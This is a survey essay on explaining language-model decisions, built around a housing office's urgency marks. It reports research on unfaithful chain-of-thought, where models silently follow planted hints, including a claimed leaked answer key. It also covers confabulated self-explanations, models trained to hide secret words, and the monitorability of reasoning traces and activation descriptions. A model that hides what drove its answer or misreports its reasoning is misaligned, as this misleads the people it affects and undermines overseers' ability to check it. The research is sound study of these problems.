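Changing "hall" to "bedroom" is easy, but changing how serious the damp sounds means rewriting much of the letter, and an office might use another language model to do that. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) tested how well explanations based on such rewrites match known causes.

The researchers made their own texts so that they would know the right answer in advance. For one of their three datasets, they specified how traits such as gender, education and work experience influence each other and the quality of a job applicant. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, turned each set of traits into a personal statement. To make a counterfactual, the researchers changed one trait, recalculated every trait that depends on it, kept all the random elements the same and had GPT-4o write the statement again. The difference between a model's outputs on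 the two statements gave the true effect of the change. The other two datasets consist of patients' descriptions of their symptoms and interviews with nurses about violence at work.

The researchers then asked another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to make the same changes by editing the original texts. Averaged over five models and the three datasets, effects estimated from these edits had an error of 0.55, where 0 is perfect. The estimates put the effects of two changes in the right order only 49% of the time, about as often as chance. The best method searched a collection of existing texts for those that already had the desired trait and were most similar to the original. Its error was 0.34, and it got the order right 74% of the time.

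Earlier research found that edits by language models work very well. But Toker and colleagues explain that people had written the reference texts in those tests, also by making small edits, so the tests mostly measured whether a model edits like a person. Better instructions might help a little. Toker and colleagues report that the editing model did best when told which traits to hold fixed and which could change as a result, but their average results were slightly better when it was told to hold all the other traits fixed. No version came close to the best search method.

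Claims about literal edits still hold despite these results. If adding "emergency" reliably changes the mark, that is a fact about the model, whoever added the word. The office's explanation may be wrong when it describes a change in the world, such as "If your damp had been more serious, we would have marked your letter 'urgent'." A tenant with worse damp would have written a different letter, perhaps mentioning a cough or a ruined mattress, and the editing model can produce only a guess at that letter. The office would do better to find real letters from tenants with worse damp and run those through the model.

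*LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) uses model-written edits to map how a model handles a whole task. The model first labels a set of texts and lists the concepts that distinguish its labels, such as sensitivity to light in descriptions of migraine. It then rewrites each text repeatedly, changing one concept at a time. The program keeps a rewrite only if the intended concept changed and no more than one or two others did. An algorithm then uses all these texts to draw a graph with arrows from concepts to other concepts and to the label.

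Nobody knows the true graph, so the researchers tested whether the concepts with arrows pointing directly to the label predicted it better than other sets of concepts did. Across three models and three tasks, these concepts were 2 to 8 percentage points more accurate than the average of the alternatives. This is weak evidence because the alternatives include very small sets of concepts, which would predict poorly in any case. A concept can also predict a label without causing it. The same model also writes the edits, identifies the concepts in them and checks whether the edits worked. Such a graph might help an office choose between models, but it is too general to explain one tenant's mark.

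### What moved the mark and whether it is right

Even a perfect attribution shows only which parts of the input affected the output. *Feature salience* (2026) disputes the common assumption that the high-scoring parts carry information about the right answer. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues formally that common explanation methods can't show that a particular decision is wrong, even when combined with sound intuitions about how decisions should behave.

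One of their examples is a program trained on German credit data. It refused an applicant who had asked for 1,344, but would have accepted the same person if they had asked for 1,382. Asking for a bigger loan seems like it shouldn't help, so at least one of these decisions is wrong, but the example doesn't show which. Perhaps the program was right to refuse the smaller loan and would be wrong to grant the larger one.

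They prove the general point with a simple model. Each applicant has a score x between 0 and 1, which is also their true chance of repaying, and the lender should accept anyone whose chance is above 0.5. The program instead estimates the chance as 2x for scores below 0.5. An applicant with a score of 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4 and a refusal, which is correct. With a score of 0.26 they would have got an estimate of 0.52 and a loan. The counterfactual is true, and two such similar people should get the same decision, but the mistake is in the decision about the other person. (The paper uses 0.25 instead of 0.26. That gives an estimate of exactly 0.5, which under its own rule means a refusal, but the slip doesn't affect the argument.)

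The argument applies to the tenant. If the word "emergency" changes the mark and the office agrees that it shouldn't, at least one of the two marks is wrong. It could be the "urgent" one.

Another of their theorems, about rules that are sufficient reason for a decision, is weaker than it should be. Suppose the office's policy is that damp in the bedroom of a child with asthma is always urgent, and a letter reports exactly that. An explanation method finds that the model marks nearly every similar letter "not urgent" if it mentions damp. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude only that some similar letter has the wrong mark. But if the policy is correct and covers this letter, then this letter has the wrong mark. Their counterexample doesn't show otherwise, because it uses a person the rule doesn't cover. Even so, the explanation method wasn't needed to find the mistake. Anyone could have found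 it from the policy and the letter, without knowing what influenced the model's mark.

Changing the input can support a challenge to a decision when the change corrects a mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if a program decides correctly on accurate information, and correcting an error in the input reverses its decision, the original decision was wrong. If the office's software had cut off the second page of the tenant's letter, and the model marked the full letter "urgent", the tenant would have a strong case. The proof assumes that the model decides correctly when given the full letter, but an office that disputes this can hardly defend using the model.

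A counterfactual can also expose an unacceptable reason. Suppose the answer changes from "not urgent" to "urgent" when only the tenant's name is changed to one that suggests a different ethnic background. The tenant could then demand a new decision, whether or not the damp was serious. Huang and Grote defend this use of counterfactuals, and require only enough evidence to trigger a review, not to overturn the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set aside ethical objections of this kind, so the two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

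Attribution can also show a reviewer where to look. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had Llama-3-8B check its own answers to 2,000 questions. It told right answers from wrong ones much better when it saw only the passages that had most influenced each answer than when it saw the whole text. At the housing office, an employee could read the two or three old letters with the highest scores. If they were about condensation on a bathroom mirror, the employee would have good reason to send someone to look at the tenant's wall.

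## Using the model's own account of its reasoning

Testing altered prompts can take hundreds of runs, while the model will write an explanation of the mark in seconds if an employee asks. It may also have written out some reasoning before it gave the mark. Whether an office should send this text to the tenant depends on where the text came from and whether anyone has checked it. Offices will be tempted to send it because it is quick to get and easy to read.

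### Traces, summaries and self-explanations

Developers train many current models, called "reasoning models", to write a chain of thought, or trace, before they answer, because this improves their answers. The trace becomes part of the text from which the model computes its answer, so it can influence that answer. If the trace contains "The tenant mentions no health problem, so this can wait", those words may have contributed to the mark. They may also have made no difference, because the model might have given the same mark without them.

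Products often hide the trace and show a summary instead. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) contrasts OpenAI's o1, which hid its trace and sometimes gave users a cleaned-up summary, with DeepSeek's R1, which showed its full trace, often several pages for a simple problem. The summary plays no part in producing the answer. At best it is evidence of what the trace contained, and a customer who cannot see the trace cannot check the summary against it.

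A model gives a self-explanation after its answer, when somebody asks why it answered as it did. The explanation can't have caused the answer, so it is useful only if the model has some information about what did. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs. That is a little too strong, because if the employee asks in the same conversation, the model's attention can draw on activations from the earlier text, though only experiments can show whether this helps. But if the employee pastes the letter into a new conversation and asks why it got "not urgent", the model has only the letter and the mark to go on, so its reply is a guess that any other model could have made.

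### The hint test

It is hard to check whether a trace is faithful, because nobody knows what really produced the answer. The hint test solves this problem by planting a cause:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, with a hint in the prompt that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
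4. Count how many of the traces in those cases admit the influence of the hint.

If the hint changes 30 answers out of 100 and 12 of those 30 traces mention its influence, the acknowledgment rate is 12/30, or 40%. The other 70 questions don't count because the hint didn't change their answers.

The method comes from *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023). According to *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, a blog post critical of how people use such results, Turpin and colleagues compared sets of similar cases that differed in one biasing feature. The feature affected the models' answers, but their written reasoning did not mention it.

 

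*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that one such feature was a pattern in the position of the right answers among the demonstrations. The housing office could accidentally create a similar bias by pasting in all the urgent letters first.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) measured how often a reasoning model's account of its reasoning mentions a hint that changed its answer. The rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

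Young then tested 12 reasoning models from nine families, all with downloadable weights, on 498 questions from two standard exams. He ran each question on each model once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. Five of the hints added text to the prompt, and together they changed 10,276 answers.

| Hint | What the prompt contained | Answers changed | Traces that admitted it |
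|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | A claim that the model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A claim that a Stanford professor favoured this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags that appeared to give the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| Grader | A claim that the automatic grader expected this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Unethical information | A claim that the answer came from unauthorised access to the key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

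The sixth hint, which only moved the target answer to the top of the list, changed 186 answers. Young left it out of these rates. Across all the models, 69.7% of traces included an acknowledgment of the hint, but the rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of this variation. Two models, both with 32 billion weights, had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%.

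DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost double its result in Anthropic's study. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the provider may have updated the model, and that his judge accepted a broader range of admissions. The rates depend heavily on how the traces are judged. These come from Claude Sonnet 4, which assessed whether the trace depended on the hint. A second method, which began with a keyword search, gave 82.6% overall and 97.3% for the professor hint. So nearly every trace mentioned the professor, but Claude Sonnet 4 judged that only about half gave his opinion as a reason for the answer.

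The models' rankings differ between Young's two methods, although he writes that they stay stable. Qwen3.5-27B rises from seventh to first, and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think falls from third to ninth. He also ran each prompt only once, so some answers may have changed by chance rather than because of the hint. In those cases, a trace that left out the hint was not unfaithful. An office shouldn't choose a model because it scores a few points higher in such a ranking. It can rely on the broader result that every model sometimes left out the hint under both methods.

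The test measures only whether a trace mentions one planted influence, so even the traces counted in the 89.9% may still omit others. The consistency hint is the most worrying one for the tenant. If the new letter mentions that the office marked the last one "not urgent", that detail could sway the model, and it resembles the kind of hint that traces mentioned least often.

### What drops out between the trace and the answer

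*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) uses much the same data and searches the traces and final answers separately for words connected with the hint. Among 10,506 answers that followed a hint, such words appeared in both places in 32.4% of cases, only in the trace in 55.4%, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. For GPT-OSS-120B, they appeared in 93% of traces but in none of the answers.

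Much of this apparent concealment comes from the answer format. The prompt asked the model to select one option, and in most of the cases Young examined from the models with the largest gaps, the answer was just a letter, such as "C", so it couldn't mention a professor. The same is true of the housing office's model, whose answer "not urgent" contains no reasons.

In the worrying cases, the model added reasons. In one, the hint favoured the claim that diabetic patients are less likely to have encrusted catheters. DeepSeek-R1's trace contained an argument for a different option, but the model defended the hinted claim in its answer, on the grounds that diabetes dilutes the urine and so leaves fewer minerals to build up. Young found none of this argument in the trace. It is a confabulation, and a patient who read only the answer would have no reason to suspect it.

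### Influences from documents in the prompt

The model has to work out what the office means by "urgent" from the 40 old letters, not from a hint of a sentence or two. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) studied influences closer to this in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They tested 15 models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6, on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. The prompt also contained evidence of the user's preferences, either as a plain summary or as raw material such as emails. This evidence was either in the user's message or in text that a software tool had returned.

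Answers followed the user's preference in roughly half of the cases. Gema and colleagues then counted the traces that included a stated decision to tailor the answer, a stricter requirement than mentioning the preference. On all 15 models, fewer traces met this requirement when the model had to infer the preference from raw material, and fewer met it when the material came from a tool rather than the user's message. This second difference ranged from 8 percentage points on GLM 5.2 to 77 on OLMo 3.1-32B.

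Instructing models to attribute information to its sources did not reliably help. It narrowed the gap between tools and user messages in unstated influence for seven models but widened it for four. In four of those seven, the gap narrowed mostly because the traces disclosed less about preferences in the user's message. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning made little difference.

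If the office's software fetches the old letters with a tool, the tenant's case has both features that made traces less informative. The comparison isn't exact, since training may discourage a model from admitting that it flatters a user's politics, while following the office's examples isn't embarrassing. But traces can leave out helpful material too. Young cites Cornish and Rogers's study of 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 reported harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. So if the trace doesn't mention the old letters, the office can't infer that they had no effect on the model's conclusion.

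The office might also paste its repairs policy into the prompt, but the model might not follow it. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined cases in which models departed from a source document. In 65.1% of Claude's traces, an argument that the document was misinformation came before an answer that departed from it. GPT-4o's most common failure was to discuss the document's structure and then depart from the document without comment. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* treats the first pattern as the greater danger because the trace looks responsible. The second is worse for the tenant, because the first at least gives an employee who reads the trace an argument against the office's policy to investigate.

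Newer models may also write down less of their reasoning. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra writes out only crucial steps and handles elementary ones internally. Marking a letter about damp is probably elementary, so such a model might not write out how it did it.

### Self-explanations as predictions

One way to test a self-explanation is to treat it as a prediction. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten models label a text, edit it as little as possible so that their own label would change, and then label the edited text. An edit counted as faithful if the label did change. The models came from the older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families and had 1 billion to 72 billion weights. The two tasks were judging whether film reviews were positive and whether one sentence followed from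 another.

Larger models did much better. On the film reviews, averaged over three ways of asking, the smallest Llama model changed its own label in about 4% of attempts and the largest in 89%. Across all the models and both tasks, the rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

One of the three ways was to have the model first list the words that had caused its label and then edit only those. In 15 of 20 comparisons, its edits best matched the passages people had marked as important. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that asking for reasons first makes explanations look more human but less faithful. The evidence that they look more human is strong, although the study measured overlap with people's choices and did not ask readers whether they were convinced. The evidence that they are less faithful is mixed. This method changed the label less often than asking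 within the original conversation in 13 of 20 comparisons, but more often than the plain request in 11 of 20. For the three largest Qwen models, it did worse than both alternatives on both tasks.

A successful edit also explains little about the original mark. If the model adds "There is a gas leak" to the tenant's letter and the mark becomes "urgent", we learn what would have been enough for "urgent", but very little about why damp was not.

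Most self-explanations are ordinary sentences rather than edits. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether these help an observer predict what the model will do next. A model answered a question, for example whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Other models then predicted its answer for a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

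gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 84%, the gain is 0.04/0.20, or 20%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the gain was between 11% and 37%. So the explanations were informative, but even the best left most wrong predictions uncorrected.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five models predicting the next answer got it wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course and killing four men, or swerving and killing four women. It chose to stay on course, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.

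Mayne and colleagues also found that a model's own explanations predicted its behaviour better than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. They infer that models have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no evidence of this. They trained two small models to predict how edits to a prompt would change behaviour, and each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own.

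The two studies used different models and tasks, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Both results would also make sense if a model's explanations reflect its general tendencies, since the same weights produce the explanations and the answers. Knowing a model's tendencies helps predict its behavior but doesn't reveal what happened in a particular run. For example, Anthropic has described a model that gave the schoolbook method when asked how it had added two numbers, although it had used a different one.

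### The dispute over whether traces are reasoning

Many researchers treat a model's chain of thought as showing what happens inside the model. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought also presented it as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI.

Kambhampati and colleagues accept that writing a trace improves answers, but deny that users can read it as an explanation. In the training they describe, a program checks only the final answer, not the steps before it, and adjusts the weights to make texts that end in right answers more likely. Words such as "aha" and "wait" may appear only because they are common in people's rough work. DeepSeek gave R1 extra training partly because an earlier version mixed English and Chinese in its traces, so a trace is readable partly by design.

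Kambhampati and colleagues rely largely on studies that found that the steps in traces often don't lead logically to the solution. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes whether a trace is valid, meaning that its steps are sound, from whether it is faithful, meaning that the model relied on it. The studies tested validity, so they are weaker evidence than they look. Suppose a trace contains "Damp never harms anyone, so this can wait." That is bad reasoning, but if the model relied on it, the tenant needs to know that.

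An answer that doesn't follow from the trace at all is a more serious problem. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examined 697 traces in which models had counted wrongly. In 434 of them, a reader could not derive the answer from the written steps. In some traces, the model described counting without doing any, and in others it endorsed a number that had appeared before the counting began.

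The reply to the sceptics is that a trace is informative when the model needs it to work out the answer. A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much computation it can do before it produces the next token. In a long calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggests that traces might contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice. METR recommends treating the trace as a scratchpad rather than a narrative about the model's reasoning.

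*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies which found that reasoning traces tend to be faithful when the model needs them to perform well. It also cites evidence that models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that answers depend more on the trace when the problem requires more computation and the model has been trained to reason.

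Neither the hint tests nor the counting failures refute this reply. A model can copy a professor's answer without writing out any steps, so the hint tests examine traces where they are least necessary. The counting failures fit the reply, because a model that needed to write out its steps and didn't do so properly would probably get the answer wrong. But the reply does little to help someone whose letter has the wrong mark if the traces behind wrong answers are often the ones that explain least.

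For the damp letter, the sceptics have the better case. The model can probably mark a short letter without writing anything down, so there is little reason to expect that the mark depended on the trace. If the provider allows it, the office can check by rerunning the prompt with the written reasoning switched off. If the marks stay the same, the model did not need the trace, although the trace may still have influenced the original mark. If the office ran a model on its own computers, it could test for that influence directly by changing a step in the trace and letting the model continue from there. Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023 and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly between tasks.

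### When the tenant may read the model's words

The office should give the tenant a reason that the model wrote only if reruns have confirmed it, and should present the reruns as the evidence. This takes four steps:

1. Turn the reason into a prediction. "The letter mentions no health problem" predicts that adding one will change the mark.
2. Run the original and the edited prompt as many times as the comparison requires.
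3. If the prediction holds, report what happened. If it fails, leave the reason out.
4. If the employee tried many reasons before one worked, repeat the successful test, because it may have succeeded by chance.

Karvonen and colleagues show that software can do much of this work. Their program found that the model Gemma 3 described a piece of code incorrectly in 26 of 30 runs. It generated the hypothesis that the names "max" and "min" caused the mistake, and tested it by replacing them with "a" and "b". The mistake then appeared in only 1 of 30 runs. A complete investigation cost $1 to $2.

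A sentence such as "I weighed all the circumstances carefully" makes no testable prediction, so it should never go into the reply. The employee should also test the old letters, even if the model never mentioned them.

Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest two further uses for the text a model writes. First, a person can assess it as an argument. If the model writes that damp on an outside wall often comes from a blocked gutter, a repairs officer can check the gutter, whether or not that reasoning influenced the mark. Second, a model can put tested findings into plain language. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that models sometimes add or omit causes, so an employee has to compare the draft with the test results.

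The tenant may ask to see everything the model wrote. People often find such text persuasive even when the answer is wrong, so each piece needs a label beside it.

| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| A reason that reruns confirmed | "The program suggested this reason. We tested it by changing your letter, and the mark changed." |
| The raw trace | "The program wrote this before it gave the mark. It may leave out what decided the mark." |
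| A summary of the trace | "This is an automatic summary. We have not seen the full text." |
| An untested self-explanation | "The program wrote this afterwards, when we asked it why. We do not know whether it is true." |
| An argument about the damp | "The program suggested this. It may not be why your letter got its mark. A repairs officer will check it." |

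## Looking at the model's internal computation

Reruns show which changes to the prompt change the mark, but not how the model gets from the prompt to the mark. Anyone who has the model's weights can record its activations as it reads the tenant's letter. The recording alone would be no use to the tenant, because it consists of many millions of unlabelled numbers. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained models work inside, have built tools that turn these numbers into a list of concepts, a diagram, an answer to a question or a paragraph of prose. Output that is closer to ordinary language takes less expertise to read but is harder to check.

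### Lists of features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to describe an activation h as a mixture of a few patterns from a long list, and then to rebuild h from that description:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each d is a fixed pattern of numbers called a feature, each f is the strength of that feature in this activation, and b is a constant. Training penalises the total of the strengths, so nearly all of them are zero for any one activation.

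The features come without names, so a person or another language model names each one by reading the passages where that feature is strongest and looking for what they have in common. If those passages are about dripping taps, loose hinges and flaking paint, one researcher might call the feature "minor repairs" and another "things tenants complain about". A concept that has no feature of its own can't appear in the list.

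A feature can also be strong without mattering much to the output. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied how GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the name that appears only once. Munigety found features that were very strong for one particular name. Removing one of them reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one by 0.7, compared with an average lead of 3.7. But the model still gave the right name on 98% of prompts after Munigety removed fifteen such features at once. Less specific features also tended to affect the answer more than those most specific to one name. So even if a "minor repairs" feature is strong in the tenant's letter, the office still has to test whether it affected the mark.

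### Graphs of causes

In an attribution graph, each point is a feature, and each arrow is an estimate of how much one feature affected another feature or the answer. Each graph covers one prompt and one answer.

The best-known example comes from *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, in which Anthropic examined how Claude adds 36 and 59. Anthropic found two parallel routes, one that estimates the size of the sum and another that works out the last digit exactly from the 6 and the 9. Only one number of about the right size ends in 5, so the model answers 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it instead described the method children learn at school, in which you add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the one, then add the tens.

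The model did not add 36 and 59 by the school method it described, though that method is correct and nobody reading the reply would have doubted it. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of doing them. If so, when the tenant asks about the mark, the model could easily give an explanation that doesn't match how it reached its answer.

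Rerunning the model would probably not have exposed this. Both methods give 95, and both give the right answer for other numbers too, so changing the numbers would distinguish them only if the model made a mistake that revealed which method it used. This is a good reason to look inside a model. But the example shows that a model can give a false explanation of a right answer, not how often this happens. The graph also leaves out much of the computation.

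### Answers to questions

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. In the method described in *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), the user runs the other model on a text, copies its activations from one or more positions, and inserts them into the oracle's prompt alongside a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", which the oracle answers in words.

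The researchers trained their oracles on about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about instructions the first model had received, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and some required the oracle to give the words just before or after the activation. They then tested the oracles on models that had been trained to keep secrets. One group of these models gave hints about a secret word but never stated it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool for looking inside a model. The word was not in the prompt, so the oracle must have got it from the activations.

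The user's question can also lead the oracle to guess a plausible answer, such as "yes" when asked whether the model treated the damp as minor. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could move scores by about 10% in either direction (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). One oracle, asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, made up an explanation about memorable brand names.

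Oracles can also fail to report information that is in the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, July 2026) trained oracles on activations from models that were hiding a word. Training an oracle on a particular model made it worse at reading that model. In the clearest case, an ordinary oracle named the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models with a different secret and 35% for oracles trained on models with the same secret. Simple classifiers could still find the word inside the oracle, so the information had reached the oracle but not its answer. The effect was smaller for models trained to refuse all questions about the secret. So, as with a trace, the old letters may have had an influence that the oracle doesn't mention.

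### Descriptions in prose

Someone who doesn't know what happened inside a model may not know what to ask an oracle. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, describe an activation without needing a question. An NLA consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. Training repeats these steps:

1. The software runs the original model on a text and copies the activation h at one layer and one position.
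2. The verbalizer receives only h and writes a description of it, z.
3. The reconstructor receives only z and calculates an activation from it.
4. The software compares the result with h and adjusts both models to bring the two closer together.

The quantity that training tries to reduce is the reconstruction loss:

L = average of ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

The double bars stand for the length of the difference between the two lists of numbers. To make the loss easier to interpret, the researchers convert it into the fraction of variance explained:

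variance explained = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always gave the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If always giving the average produces a mean squared error of 0.50 and using the descriptions reduces it to 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.7.

Untrained copies of a model produce nonsense at this task, so the team first trained them on examples written by Claude Opus 4.5, which read snippets of text and described what a language model might be "thinking" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. The variance explained was then 0.3 to 0.4, and training on the reconstruction loss raised it to 0.6 to 0.8. The descriptions therefore start out as one model's guesses about another, and the team accepts that this introduces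 unknown biases.

The loss doesn't reward truth, or even readable English. In early experiments without the first stage, some descriptions turned into garbled text while reconstruction kept improving. The two models could also have developed a private code hidden in ordinary sentences. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

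### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

The team gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had planned its rhyme.

To test this, the researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other to get a difference Δ. They then added Δ to the model's real activation at that point:

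h → h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the push. With a strong enough push, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. This kind of steering worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The experiment is good evidence that the NLA had found something the model uses. It's weaker evidence that the model had a plan, because adding a mouse-like pattern might make the word "mouse" more likely anywhere. A second experiment avoids this problem. The prompt asked for an odd number but also contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference, odd answers became much more common, although the edit mentioned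 no particular answer. However, the model's behaviour in this test was fragile, and the researchers had trouble reproducing it through Anthropic's public service.

Neither experiment shows that a whole description is true. The description that mentioned the rabbit also quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt.

### Invented details

Inventions of this kind are common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Opus 4.6 on ordinary texts and had a smaller model check each claim in the descriptions against the text. NLAs produced false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training even as reconstruction improved.

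The NLA's claims about themes were true more often than its claims about details. For a text on Korean historical records, for example, it got the subject right but named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims that recurred at several nearby positions were also more likely to be true than claims that appeared only once. Deleting a true claim from a description usually harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference was too unreliable to identify individual false claims. Anthropic says in its summary for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), that it reads the descriptions for themes and tries to confirm findings by other methods before fully trusting them.

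Suppose an NLA description of the tenant's letter contains three claims: that the letter complains about a household problem, that the tenant has a child with asthma, and that the model regards the problem as minor. An employee can check the first two against the letter and cross out the asthma if it was invented. But they have nothing to compare the third claim with, and it's the only one relevant to the mark. The rules about themes and repetition don't help much, because the researchers established them for claims about the text, not about the model's reasoning.

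### What a good reconstruction proves

According to *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), people still judge natural language autoencoders (NLAs) mainly by variance explained. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object that this measures the wrong thing, because a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. Similarly, a library's shelf mark identifies a book without describing its contents.

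*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves the objection by showing that no reconstruction score, however high, can rule out descriptions that reverse the truth. If a verbalizer swapped the words "urgent" and "trivial", and the reconstructor had learned to reverse the swap, every activation would be reconstructed exactly as before. The score would not change, but a tenant who read the description would learn the opposite of the truth.

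That doesn't mean real NLAs do this, and a complete swap seems unlikely when training starts from plain English. But Denamganaï also cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner, who started an NLA on implausible descriptions. Its variance explained reached 0.68, close to the 0.70 of a standard NLA, but a judge model rated only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard one. Training for reconstruction had done little to make the descriptions more plausible.

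Denamganaï then tested whether real descriptions help a reader tell true from false. For each of about 95 conversations, a language model wrote short true statements and then false versions that changed one or two details. A judge model had to pick out the true statement. Its results were put on a scale where 0% is its score with a description of the wrong conversation and 100% is a perfect score. The judge reached 92% to 100% when it read the conversation itself, but with the NLA's description it reached only 12% for the model Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. The descriptions were much better at showing which conversation they came from. In the tenant's case, such a description might help a reader tell a letter about damp from one about a broken lift, but probably not damp in the hall from damp in a bedroom.

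These conversations were an easy case because every question could be answered from the text. Denamganaï also ran a version of the hint test, in which the question was whether a hint had caused the model's answer. The activation contained some of this information, since a simple classifier could partly detect the hint's effect from it. Yet none of the 1,095 descriptions from two models mentioned a hint. The test covered only one position in each prompt, so descriptions at other positions might have done better.

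### What the input already reveals

Another test of these tools is whether they provide anything that a careful reader of the prompt would miss. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) compared tools that put activations into words against a language model given only the original text and the same questions. On existing tests, the activations didn't seem to add anything. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise concede that a language model with the full input would probably do well on the main tests they used to track their NLAs' progress.

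In the experiment most relevant to the tenant, from *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen and colleagues had a strong model, Claude Opus 4.8, predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change another model's behaviour. Opus 4.8 saw either the conversation alone or the conversation plus the output of a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or an NLA. None of the three tools improved its predictions. Their output usually included both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour it affected, but almost never the connection between them, which is what someone who asks "Why?" wants to know. In cases where the edit did change the behaviour, a cause appeared in the NLA's output only 0.6% of the time.

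In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (November 2026), Bazzani and Mossing found a case where the tool did help. They asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to guess an author's age group, an author's native language or the period in which a book was written. With almost every wording of the question, it guessed better from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. So the activations contained information that the model could not report when asked. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, so an office with access to a stronger model would have less use for the descriptions.

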